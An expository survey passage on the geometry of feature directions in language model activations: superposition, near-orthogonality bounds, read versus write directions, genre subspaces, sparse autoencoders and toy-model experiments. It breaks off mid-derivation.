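# Geometry of feature directions in language model activations: near-orthogonality and genre subspaces

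## Feature directions, subspaces and the claims about them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To do this, it turns the text into vectors, which are lists of a few thousand numbers. Many researchers think that properties of the text, such as being code or naming a month, correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, called feature directions. Two questions about their geometry are whether the directions in use on a given text are nearly at right angles to one another, and whether texts of different genres, such as news reports and short stories, occupy different subspaces. Each question covers several claims that can be true or false independently.

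### Vectors, angles and subspaces

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a vector of d numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer takes in a running vector for each token and adds its output to that vector. This running vector is the residual stream, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls "a natural home for feature directions". Because layers add to the stream, information from an early layer can remain there for later layers to use.

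A vector of d numbers can be pictured as an arrow from the origin in d-dimensional space, and its direction is the way the arrow points, whatever its length. Two directions can be compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is the dot product of the vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by both lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they point in opposite ways. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal. Their cosines average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096. At that d, a cosine of 0.1 is about six standard deviations from zero, so "nearly orthogonal" means little unless the cosine is compared with what chance would give.

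A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. It consists of all the points given by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. In three dimensions, two planes through the origin always share at least a line, but in four dimensions they can meet only at the origin, with every direction in one perpendicular to every direction in the other. Principal angles measure how much two subspaces overlap. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Two planes are identical if both principal angles are 0° and perpendicular in every direction if both are 90°.

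### Features as directions

Most writing on the subject uses "feature" to mean a property of the text that the model represents. Attempts at a stricter definition differ. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, for example 1 if the text is a question and 0 if it is not. Under this definition, features exist independently of any model, so one can ask which of them a given model stores. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, but did not commit to it.

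According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model has a fixed vector aᵢ for each feature i, and its activation on a text is the sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ and so on, where zᵢ is the value of feature i on that text. Working out a feature's value, such as whether the text is sarcastic, may take many layers of computation. Only the last step, from the feature values to the activation, has to be a weighted sum. Some older support comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Levine cites a more recent finding that in several public chat models, a single direction in the residual stream predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off.

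Garg and colleagues separate this hypothesis from a second one that often travels with it, linear accessibility. Here each feature also has a vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation returns the value zᵢ, at least approximately. So a feature has a direction along which the model writes it (aᵢ) and a direction along which a later layer or a researcher can read it (bᵢ), and these can differ. Put the sum for the activation into the readout and it becomes

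readout of feature i = z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + z₂(bᵢ·a₂) + z₃(bᵢ·a₃) + …

The term for feature i itself is the one wanted. Everything else is interference, the contribution that other active features make to the reading.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the point with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. To put numbers on their example, suppose the model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which are 45° apart. A text with cat at 2 and happy at 3 then gives the activation (5, 3). The dot product of this activation with the read vector (1, −1) is 2, the value of "cat", and its dot product with (0, 1) is 3, the value of "happy". Both readings are exact even though the write directions are far from orthogonal, because each read vector is orthogonal to the other feature's write vector. Any report of angles between "feature directions" therefore needs to specify whether they are read or write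 directions.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some features occupy a subspace of several dimensions rather than a single line. The months of the year, for example, form a cycle, and a cycle does not fit on a line without a break. Comparing such features means measuring the angles between small subspaces instead of between directions.

### Superposition

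In d dimensions no more than d directions can be mutually orthogonal. A model that represents more than d features must let some of their directions overlap, and this is superposition. Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that real networks do it on a large scale. Their reason is sparsity: any one text expresses only a few of the features a model knows, so two overlapping features are seldom active together, and the model gains more from the extra features than it loses through occasional interference. (Small trained networks show under what conditions this bargain pays.)

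Levine gives an example of five features whose directions are evenly spaced in a plane, 72° apart. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, reading along direction 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the cosine of 72° is 0.31. This error is tolerable. But if features 1 and 3 are active, whose directions are 144° apart, the same readout falls to 0.19, and feature 1 almost disappears. The harm from superposition therefore depends on which features occur together in a text, so the angles between those features matter as well as the angles across the whole set.

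### Two instruments: sparse autoencoders and probes

Researchers don't start with a list of a model's features, so they use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover one from activations alone. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and represents each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses an SAE with 65,536 dictionary entries. Its encoder scores every entry for a given activation, keeps the 20 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder then multiplies each of the 20 corresponding vectors by its score and adds the results. The vector that the decoder stores for an entry is called its decoder vector, and most published angles between features are angles between decoder vectors. Levine questions whether an SAE recovers the features that the network uses or imposes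 a coordinate system that merely makes activations easy to describe.

To build a probe, a researcher starts with a property and trains a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict it from activations. For example, given the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table", a probe for grammatical number computes a weighted sum of the entries in the activation at the last token and predicts "plural" if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the probe is accurate, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it, since the probe may have found something that only correlates with number. As Levine points out, testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the activation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes too.

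### Genre, register, domain and topic

Genre is the kind of text, defined by purpose and form, such as a news report, short story or manual. Topic is what the text is about. A news report and a short story about the same murder trial differ in genre but share a topic and much of their vocabulary (judge, jury, verdict, defendant). The report gives the verdict in its first sentence and attributes every claim to somebody, while the story can withhold the verdict until the last page and describe a juror's thoughts until then. A news report on a football match has the same genre as the trial report but an almost entirely different topic. In *Topic and genre in dialogue*, Decker, Breitholtz and colleagues (2023) make the same point about conversation, where a recipe can be the topic of instructions or of an argument about how best to cook the dish. They want the two concepts defined independently.

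Register is harder to separate from genre. In *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, Argamon (2019) adopts the linguists Biber and Conrad's definition of a register as a variety of language associated with a situation of use. He reports a view that register shows in the choice of words and grammar, while genre shows mainly in the structure of the whole text. The judge's sentencing remarks are in a formal legal register whether the reporter or the novelist quotes them. But Argamon finds that much of the computational literature uses "register", "genre" and "text type" interchangeably, and the survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) found no agreement on where the boundary lies. "Domain" is an even looser term. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, calls it overloaded and says it usually means a body of data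 unified by topic or genre.

The distinction between genre and topic affects how geometric results can be interpreted. If the news reports in a collection are mostly about courts and the stories mostly about families, a difference between their activations could reflect topic rather than genre, and measuring angles more precisely won't show which. The remedy is text with separate labels for genre and topic. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) provides 9,100 sentences labelled this way, each judged by three people, with 11 genres and, in the finer of two schemes, 100 topics. Having separate labels does not guarantee that they are reliable.

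### The orthogonality claim, global and local

The global version of the claim is that any two feature directions at a given layer of a model are nearly orthogonal. Writers often restrict this to unrelated features, since one would expect the directions for "dog" and "puppy" to be close together. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be exactly orthogonal to one another, so with more than d features the claim has to be about near-orthogonality. A high-dimensional space can hold far more than d nearly orthogonal directions.

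The local version of the claim requires near-orthogonality only between features that are active on the same text. Features that are never active together may overlap by any amount. The idea comes from Elhage and colleagues, who trained a small network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always appeared together. The directions within each set came out at right angles, a pattern they named a "local almost-orthogonal basis". They suggested that if real networks did the same, researchers could choose a suitable subset of text and treat the features active on it as free of superposition. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, would then be safe to use on that subset, although it is not safe in general when features overlap.

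"Local" can also refer to a place in activation space. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space into regions, gives each one a low-dimensional subspace, and describes an activation by its region and its offset within that region. On this reading, near-orthogonality has to hold among the directions that matter inside one region. The two readings coincide if texts that share features also fall in the same region, which is plausible but needs measuring.

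Global near-orthogonality implies local near-orthogonality, but not the reverse. Suppose, in two dimensions, that news reports use the features "attributed quotation" along (1, 0) and "date and place" along (0, 1), while stories use "inner thought" along (0.71, 0.71) and "scene-setting" along (−0.71, 0.71). Each pair is exactly orthogonal, but the cosine between any news feature and any story feature is 0.71 or −0.71. The local claim therefore holds exactly for pure news and pure stories, but the global claim fails badly, and the features interfere heavily in a magazine article that mixes the two kinds of writing.

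The local version gives limited protection against false readings, even on pure news. A report with "attributed quotation" at 1 and every other feature at 0 gives the correct reading for both news features, but it also gives a reading of 0.71 for "inner thought", which is absent. To keep such false readings from causing errors, the model needs a threshold below which it ignores a readout, and that threshold will also remove weak but real signals. Unlike the global version, which makes each false reading small, the local version relies on the model's non-linear filtering to deal with false readings.

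### The genre claim in three strengths

The claim that different genres occupy different subspaces can mean at least three things. The weakest is that genre can be read linearly, meaning that some weighted sum of an activation's entries distinguishes news from stories. A stronger claim is that activations on news reports vary along certain dimensions and activations on stories vary along others, so each genre has a subspace in which its activations vary more than the other genre's do. The strongest is that the model computes with those dimensions, so deleting the news dimensions harms its predictions on news but not on stories.

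Four dimensions are enough to pull the three apart. In case A, genre 1 varies along axes 1 and 2, and genre 2 along axes 3 and 4:

- genre 1: (x₁, x₂, 0, 0)
- genre 2: (0, 0, x₃, x₄)

In case B both genres vary along axes 1 and 2, and a fixed offset along axis 3 marks genre 2:

- genre 1: (x₁, x₂, 0, 0)
- genre 2: (x₁, x₂, 5, 0)

Suppose every x varies symmetrically around zero. In case B, a probe that predicts genre 2 whenever the third entry exceeds 2.5 is never wrong. Yet the two genres vary in the same plane, so both principal angles are 0°. A linear probe can therefore classify genre perfectly even when the genres have the same dimensions of variation.

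In case A, both principal angles are 90°, so the two planes are as different as possible, yet a linear probe does poorly. Any weighted sum of the four entries is distributed symmetrically around zero in both genres, so a cut-off that puts all of genre 2 on one side leaves at least half of genre 1 on that side too. With equal numbers of each genre, the best linear probe gets three in four right. A nonlinear rule that checks which pair of entries differs from zero gets all of them right. We would learn more about the model from the claim about variation, but it does not imply the claim about linear reading. Both claims hold if the average of one genre in case A is shifted far enough.

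If someone fits a subspace to genre 2 in case B without first subtracting the genre's mean, the genre will appear to use axis 3, and they may report a genre-specific dimension where there is only an offset.

If we delete axes 1 and 2 by setting those entries to zero, all of genre 1 collapses to a single point in case A, while genre 2 is unchanged. In case B, the same deletion flattens both genres equally. Deleting axis 3 instead removes the mark of genre but keeps all the variation within each genre. Whether any of these deletions harms the model's predictions depends on what later layers read. Activations could lie in two planes, as in case A, even if later layers don't use axis 2. Measuring the activations alone can't rule this out, so testing the claim about use requires an experiment that changes them.

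Knowing whether features are nearly orthogonal also doesn't tell us whether genres have their own subspaces. In the two-dimensional toy example with news features and story features, local near-orthogonality held exactly, but there was no genre subspace because both genres spanned the same plane.

### What hangs on the answers

The geometry affects whether a single dictionary of directions can serve for all texts. In case B it can, with one extra entry for the offset. In case A it can too, if it is trained on both genres; a dictionary learned from genre 1 alone would never contain axes 3 and 4. In the toy example with four features in a plane, a single dictionary leaves some activations ambiguous. The activation (0.71, 0.71) could be "inner thought" at strength 1, or "attributed quotation" and "date and place" at 0.71 each. An SAE would use the description with fewer parts, which is wrong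 if the text is a news report. Miller and colleagues draw on the theory of dictionary learning to make the general point that when dictionary vectors overlap strongly, several different sparse combinations can produce the same activation. Separate dictionaries for separate genres would remove the ambiguity here, but using them would require knowing which one applies.

Overlap between feature directions also matters for editing. Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations. If two unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.3, moving the activations by 10 along the first also moves them by 3 along the second, even if only the first change was intended. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of overlap in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They fine-tuned an SAE with a penalty on overlaps between decoder vectors, placed it in the middle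 of the model and then fine-tuned the model around it. They then swapped one man's first name for another inside the SAE while the model solved a school maths problem, over 3,960 combinations of names and problems. The new name appeared in the answer about 62.2% of the time without the penalty and about 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty. Accuracy on the maths did not differ significantly.

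The improvement is real but less consistent than it looks from those two figures. On two further measures of how much else the swap disturbed, the strictest penalty did better than no penalty, but the two milder penalties mostly did worse. The experiment also altered the model to suit the dictionary, so it is evidence of the benefits of near-orthogonality but hardly any evidence that models arrange their features that way unaided. Miller and colleagues doubt that models do. The dictionary trained without a penalty had the largest overlaps of the four, and they conclude that features do not tend towards orthogonality without some added pressure. But a penalty on overlap would be expected to reduce it, and the comparison does not show whether the unpenalised overlaps exceed what chance would produce.

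## What high-dimensional space allows

To interpret the angle between two feature directions in a trained model, we need to know how much random directions overlap, how far any arrangement could reduce that overlap, and how much overlap a readout can tolerate.

### Why random directions are nearly orthogonal

If two vectors of length 1 point in random directions in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them averages zero and has a standard deviation of exactly 1/√d, or about 0.016 for d = 4,096. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle, so we can assume the first vector lies along axis 1. The cosine is then the first entry of the second vector. That entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero. The squares of the d entries add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation is the square root of that average.

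*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) makes the same argument with a globe. The first vector points to the north pole. Every point on the equator is at right angles to the pole, and in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator.

As d grows, the distribution of the angle between two random vectors approaches a bell curve centred on 90°. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces this result to the mathematician Borel. At d = 4,096 the standard deviation is 0.9°, so about 95% of random pairs are between 88.2° and 91.8° apart. The same paper proves that, for a fixed number of vectors, the angles of different pairs become independent as d grows. This will be useful for analysing interference, which is a sum over many pairs.

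A large set of random vectors has so many pairs that even very rare overlaps turn up. Among 16,384 vectors there are 134 million pairs, and under the normal approximation the largest cosine should be about 0.09, nearly six standard deviations from zero. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the exact theory of these extremes. A cosine of 0.09 would be striking between two features that a researcher picked in advance, but not between the closest two of 16,384.

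### How many directions fit

The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension d. Garg and colleagues give a short proof using m vectors whose entries are each +1/√d or −1/√d, with every sign chosen by a fair coin toss. The cosine of two such vectors is an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how likely such an average is to be far from zero, the chance that the cosine exceeds μ in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is below m²e^(−dμ²/2). If m is less than e^(dμ²/4), that chance is less than 1, so some choice of signs keeps every cosine between −μ and μ.

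With d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the dimension squares that number, to roughly 780 million. Doubling the tolerance μ to 0.2 while keeping d at 4,096 raises the original 28,000 to the fourth power, about 6 × 10¹⁷.

Most writers on superposition, including Levine, cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for this exponential growth. The lemma guarantees that a linear map can compress m exactly orthogonal vectors from m dimensions into a space whose dimension is only a constant times log(m)/μ², while changing each dot product by at most μ. The compressed vectors are therefore nearly orthogonal.

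These counts are lower bounds. At μ = 0.05, the coin-toss argument proves only that 12 directions fit in 4,096 dimensions, even though the 4,096 coordinate axes are exactly orthogonal.

### How small the overlaps can be

The Welch bound limits overlap from the other side. For m unit vectors in d dimensions, with m greater than d, the largest cosine (ignoring its sign) is at least

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

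The table of all m² dot products between m unit vectors in d dimensions has rank at most d, so the squares of its entries add up to at least m²/d. For 16,384 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, that minimum is 65,536. The dot products of the vectors with themselves contribute 16,384. The other 268 million entries (each pair appears twice) must contribute at least 49,152, so the average squared cosine is at least 0.000183. The largest cosine in absolute value is therefore at least the square root of that, 0.0135.

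Random directions come close to this floor on average, with a typical cosine of 0.0156, and they come closer as the set grows. For 65,536 vectors, a common size for a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the floor is 0.0151, only 3% lower. So no arrangement of a large dictionary can have a noticeably lower average squared cosine over all pairs than random directions do. Arrangements can still differ in their largest overlap and in which features overlap.

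The largest overlap between vectors can be made much smaller than it is among random vectors. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) used gradient descent to shrink the largest overlaps in sets of vectors that started out random. A formula fitted to the results gives a largest cosine of about 0.02 for 16,384 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, compared with 0.09 for random vectors.

Guha then uses such a formula to estimate that Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with d = 4,096, has room for about 40 million nearly orthogonal directions. I would not rely on this number. Guha fitted the formula to sets of at most 32,000 vectors, and a simpler formula fitted to the same data gives about 2 billion. The tolerance, 0.0645, is the average cosine between the model's token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens before the first layer) plus two standard deviations. It therefore describes embeddings,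 not features, and some pairs exceed it, although the formula needs a limit that holds for every pair. The same measure would give 0.031 for random vectors, so 0.0645 is no sign that training packed the embeddings more tightly than chance. Guha warns that capacity describes what is geometrically possible, not what a model uses.

### What interference adds up to

Suppose 50 features are active at strength 1 in a 4096-dimensional space, and to check for an absent feature, the model computes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The result should be 0, but it is the sum of 50 cosines, one for each active feature. If the directions are random, the variances of the cosines add, so the noise in the result has a standard deviation of √(50/4096), or about 0.11.

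A threshold of 0.5 is then 4.5 standard deviations away, and an absent feature crosses it about three times in a million. Whether that is rare enough depends on the number of features. The model would make one such mistake in about every twenty activations with 16,384 features, and about three in every activation with a million.

If every pair of features instead has a cosine of +0.05, the angles are all 87°, which is still close to perpendicular. But the 50 contributions no longer cancel. They add up to 2.5, so the readout is useless, because it is higher for an absent feature than for a present feature active alone. If the signs were random, the noise would be 0.35 and the readout would be usable, even though the average size of the cosine would still be 0.05.

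The angles among features that are active together therefore matter more than the average angle. The 50 features active on one text form 1,225 pairs, out of 134 million pairs in a set of 16,384 features. The average angle over the whole set could be close to 90 degrees even if those 1,225 pairs are far from orthogonal.

### Reading along a different direction

The +0.05 example assumes that the model reads each feature along the direction in which it writes it. Without that assumption, the problem can disappear. Vectors with a uniform cosine of 0.05 can be written as

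aᵢ = 0.975cᵢ + 0.224s,

where the cᵢ are orthogonal to one another and s is a single shared direction orthogonal to all of them. If the model reads feature i along cᵢ, scaled up by 2.6%, the shared part drops out and every readout is exact. As with the "cat" and "happy" features, what counts is the angle between each read vector and the other features' write vectors.

Proposition 9 of Garg and colleagues pushes this to an extreme. Take nearly orthogonal vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, add two more, a\* and b\*, and set

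- write vector: aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\*
- read vector: bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*

If we set λ = 3 and treat the ingredients as exactly orthogonal, bᵢ·aᵢ is 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ is 0 for j ≠ i, so every readout is perfect. Yet any two write vectors have a cosine of 0.9, as do any two read vectors. A feature's own read and write vectors have a cosine of only 0.1, an angle of 84°. Someone who measured only the angles between write vectors would wrongly conclude that the model could barely distinguish its features.

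This arrangement requires long vectors. When a readout is exact, the cosine between a feature's read and write vectors equals 1 divided by the product of their lengths. In the example, each vector has length 3.16, so the product is 10 and the cosine is 0.1. Long read vectors also amplify any noise in the activation, which is a reason to expect training not to produce the most extreme versions.

Proposition 11 shows that if every read and write vector has length at most 1 and the permitted error shrinks to zero, each feature's two vectors must coincide and different features must be orthogonal. This recovers the familiar picture of one direction per feature. The guarantee weakens quickly when either condition is relaxed. The proposition excludes only cosines above 0.55 between different features when lengths are at most 1 and the permitted error is 0.1, and only those above 0.56 when there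 is no error but lengths can reach 1.1.

This affects how to interpret sparse autoencoders, whose encoder and decoder often hold different vectors for the same feature. Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been unsure which is the "true" feature direction. On their account, the question has no single answer because the two can differ. If so, a large cosine between two decoder vectors is not enough to show that the features interfere.

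### The cost of reading linearly

Garg and colleagues study how many dimensions a model needs for m features if at most k are active at once. They require every readout to be within an error ε of the true value for every possible choice of k active features. The number of dimensions needed depends on what kind of readout is allowed.

If any method of reading the features is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough, where m is the number of features and k is the number active at once. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. One such method considers all the lists of feature values that could have produced the activation and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. It needs to know the write directions in advance.

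If each feature has to be read with a single dot product, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough. The proof uses nearly orthogonal directions for both reading and writing. If no cosine exceeds μ, the interference from k active features is at most kμ, so setting μ = ε/k keeps it within ε. Substituting this into the coin-toss count gives d ≈ 4k² ln(m)/ε². The k² appears because the largest allowed cosine shrinks as 1/k, and the dimension needed grows with the inverse square of that cosine.

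Garg and colleagues also prove that linear reading cannot do much better. Up to a constant that depends on ε, it needs at least (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions, however cleverly one chooses the read and write vectors. Their proof goes as follows:

1. The table of all products bᵢ·aⱼ has rank at most d, with entries near 1 on its diagonal. If d is too small, a theorem by Alon forces some entry off the diagonal to be large.
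2. The same holds for any sufficiently large subset of the features, so every such subset contains a pair that interferes.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are many such pairs, and that some feature must suffer interference above ε/k from at least 2k others.
4. At least k of those push its readout in the same direction. A text with exactly those k features active, and the victim absent, gives a reading above ε.

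So the text that breaks a linear readout resembles the +0.05 example, with many small overlaps of the same sign active together.

Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies when features are either present or absent and the reader only has to tell which. It also applies after adding a bias and an increasing activation function, such as the one in an ordinary neural network layer. A threshold can remove small false readings, but it doesn't remove the k² growth in the worst case.

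### Typical texts instead of the worst one

Most sets of active features never occur in a language model, so a guarantee doesn't need to cover every possible set. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee for one set of k active features, chosen independently of their directions, when all the directions are drawn at random. A number of dimensions proportional to k log m is then enough for every readout to be accurate with high probability, even though the readouts are linear.

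The saving comes from overlaps cancelling each other. The worst-case argument adds up the sizes of the overlaps, which gives kμ, while Vompa adds up their variances, which gives k/d. The chance that interference on one feature exceeds t is then at most 2e^(−dt²/2k). Multiplying this by m bounds the chance that interference exceeds t on any of the m features.

The difference is large at realistic sizes. With 4,096 dimensions, a million features, a permitted error of 0.5 and no other noise, the worst-case construction guarantees accurate readouts for any 4 active features. Vompa's bound allows 26, with a 99% chance that all million readouts are accurate. Both numbers are conservative because the conditions behind them are sufficient but not necessary.

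Vompa checked the arithmetic by simulating random directions, with 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. The predicted failure rates approached the observed ones as failures became rare. This confirms the mathematics for random directions but doesn't show whether a language model's directions behave the same way, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

I worry most about the independence assumption. The theorem requires the directions to be independent of which features occur together, but the same combinations recur throughout a model's training data. Vompa's own example is "Christmas" and "December". A model may give them similar directions because they usually occur together and the overlap then helps. This makes the phrase "Christmas in July" harder to read correctly. The bound might still hold on average over random sets of features but fail on the sets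 that real texts contain.

A model might also get around the limits on linear reading by decoding in several steps, for instance by finding the strongest feature, subtracting it and then looking for the next. Vompa tested sparse autoencoders on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions. Prediction loss rose by 0.100 with an ordinary one-step encoder and by 0.041 with an encoder that subtracts one feature at a time. But another multi-step encoder, which Vompa designed, did worse than the one-step version when it ran for 8 or 16 steps. Vompa attributes the subtracting encoder's advantage to a few very large coefficients that are best removed early. The result therefore gives little reason to think that the model's features are packed too densely for linear reading.

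### From capacity to trained models

Near-orthogonality is available in any space of a few thousand dimensions, and it costs nothing. Among 50 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine should be only about 0.05. If a model's 50 active features turn out to be that close to orthogonal, training need not have arranged them at all. Departures from chance would tell us more, especially if they depend on which features occur together. (Whole subspaces need a baseline of their own, because they overlap by chance much more than single directions do.)

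These theorems show that suitable directions exist, or that random ones usually work, but they don't describe the directions that training produces. A model learns its directions by reducing its prediction error, and overlap between them may help or hurt. Garg and colleagues also point out that a layer with a few thousand neurons takes only a few thousand dot products, so it cannot separately read the exponential number of features that the previous layer could store. It is unknown how successive layers would divide the reading of these features.

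Levine lists the trade-off between overlap and performance as an open problem, even for the small network of Elhage and colleagues, where researchers choose the features. One suggested starting point is to prove or refute that a training penalty on the average squared overlap also lowers the largest overlap.

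## Small networks trained on known features

In a small network, researchers can choose the features and watch training arrange their directions. They then know what each direction represents, which nobody knows in advance for a language model, and they can change which features occur together to see how the angles between them change. These experiments have led to two conflicting predictions about features that are active on the same text, one that they are nearly at right angles and the other that they point in similar directions.

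### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to squeeze a list of feature values through a narrow layer and then restore it. As in the linear representation hypothesis, the activation h is a sum of vectors wᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's value zᵢ. The network then reads feature i back along the same vector wᵢ:

restored value of feature i = ReLU(wᵢ·h + cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is a learned constant called the bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A network that reconstructs its own input like this is called an autoencoder. Because this network uses the same vector to write a feature and to read it, it cannot use the "cat" and "happy" arrangement, in which the writing and reading directions differ.

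Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared error between the true and restored values, weighted by each feature's importance. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

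The first overlaps to appear were antipodal pairs, in which two vectors point in opposite directions. Suppose two features share one dimension, one written along +1 and the other along −1. If the first has value 0.8 and the second is absent, the readouts are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the second into the correct 0. But if the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the activation is 0.2 and the network outputs 0.2 and 0. The arrangement therefore works only if the two features are rarely active together, and it also depends on the ReLU. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as two features in one dimension become sparser, a ReLU readout comes to explain nearly all of their variance, while a linear readout never explains more than half.

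With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the feature vectors formed small regular shapes, including antipodal pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues computed the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself. This fraction is 1/2 in an antipodal pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon, and the trained features clustered at such values. Separate shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes did not interfere. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably partly specific to the toy model.

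More recent work on larger versions gives some support to that caution. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 features, with about 50 active at a time. Below a certain width, the network left some features out. They predicted the network's error fairly well by treating the overlaps between feature directions as random noise, about as large as random directions would produce. This approximation ignores fine structure, so it doesn't rule out small regular shapes. The features were also all independent of one another. If training produces a clear pattern of angles in a large network, correlations between features are the most likely source.

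### The argument from co-occurrence

Elhage and colleagues also varied which features occurred together. In a correlated set, the features were either all zero or all active. In an anticorrelated set, at most one could be active at a time. Anticorrelated features tended to overlap, ideally as antipodal pairs. The arrangement of correlated features depended on how much room there was:

- With enough room, they lay at right angles.
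- With less room, they lay side by side.
- With too little room for both, two features merged into a single direction that stored their sum and lost their difference.

In one experiment, a network represented three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became more frequent, each pair gradually merged.

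Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, propose that superposition depends more fundamentally on mutual exclusiveness than on sparsity. Features that never occur together can share dimensions, because at most one of them contributes to any activation. If two features often occur together, sharing dimensions would corrupt the readings of both, so training should push them towards right angles. They think mutually exclusive features are common. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token.

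They tested this with 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and each group had one active feature three-quarters of the time and none otherwise. After training, features from different groups were orthogonal, while features within a group overlapped. Each group took up five dimensions. (Huang and Hahn then built a method for finding such subspaces in language models, which a later section covers.)

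For features with continuous values, this kind of network makes no error only if no two feature vectors have a positive dot product, and at most 2d vectors in d dimensions can satisfy that. Huang and Hahn's network had 40 features in 12 dimensions, above the limit of 24, and left about 6% of the variance unexplained. Features that are simply on or off can be packed more tightly. For example, 20 mutually exclusive on/off features fit exactly in a plane if their vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, but each vector then needs a length of about 4.5 and a large negative bias.

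If the argument holds for genre, features of the same genre should be nearly orthogonal, while features of different genres can overlap. This does not give each genre its own subspace. In the experiment with two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, so each set spanned all ten dimensions. If the sets were genres, their subspaces would be identical, and every principal angle between them would be 0°.

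*Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses the term "incidental interference" for overlap between features that rarely or never occur together, and distinguishes it from structural interference. According to the paper, treating features as independent directions can lose information when their arrangement is itself meaningful. The main challenge to the co-occurrence argument is an experiment in which the overlaps are meaningful in this way.

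### Words from Wikipedia as features

The 2022 experiments used artificial features that were either independent or belonged to small sets that switched on together. Words in real text have many correlations of different strengths. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) kept the ReLU autoencoder but replaced the artificial features with words.

They used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and took its 10,000 most frequent words after removing common function words such as prepositions. They divided the text into records, which are lines or paragraphs, and represented every block of 20 consecutive records by a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, with a 1 for each word that appears anywhere in the block. This list, called a bag of words, ignores order and repetition. They trained the autoencoder to compress and reconstruct these lists,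 using about 1.6 million blocks. Each feature is the presence of a particular word, so all the features are known exactly.

The restored value of word i is the ReLU of three terms added together:

- the signal, |wᵢ|²zᵢ, which comes from the word itself
- the interference, (wᵢ·wⱼ)zⱼ summed over every other word j
- the bias, cᵢ

In the toy models of 2022, interference was mostly noise to be kept small or made negative so that the ReLU would remove it. Prieto and colleagues argue that interference can be useful if words are correlated, and they call this constructive interference. For example, a block that contains "December" is more likely than average to contain "Christmas", so a positive contribution from "December" to the readout of "Christmas" usually moves that readout closer to the correct value.

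It works perfectly if the covariance of the features has low rank. The covariance is the table of how strongly each pair of features varies together, and its rank is the number of independent patterns needed to produce that variation. Suppose the rank is no greater than the number of dimensions. An autoencoder without a ReLU can then restore every value exactly by projecting the data onto their principal components. The interference on feature i, with values measured from their averages, is

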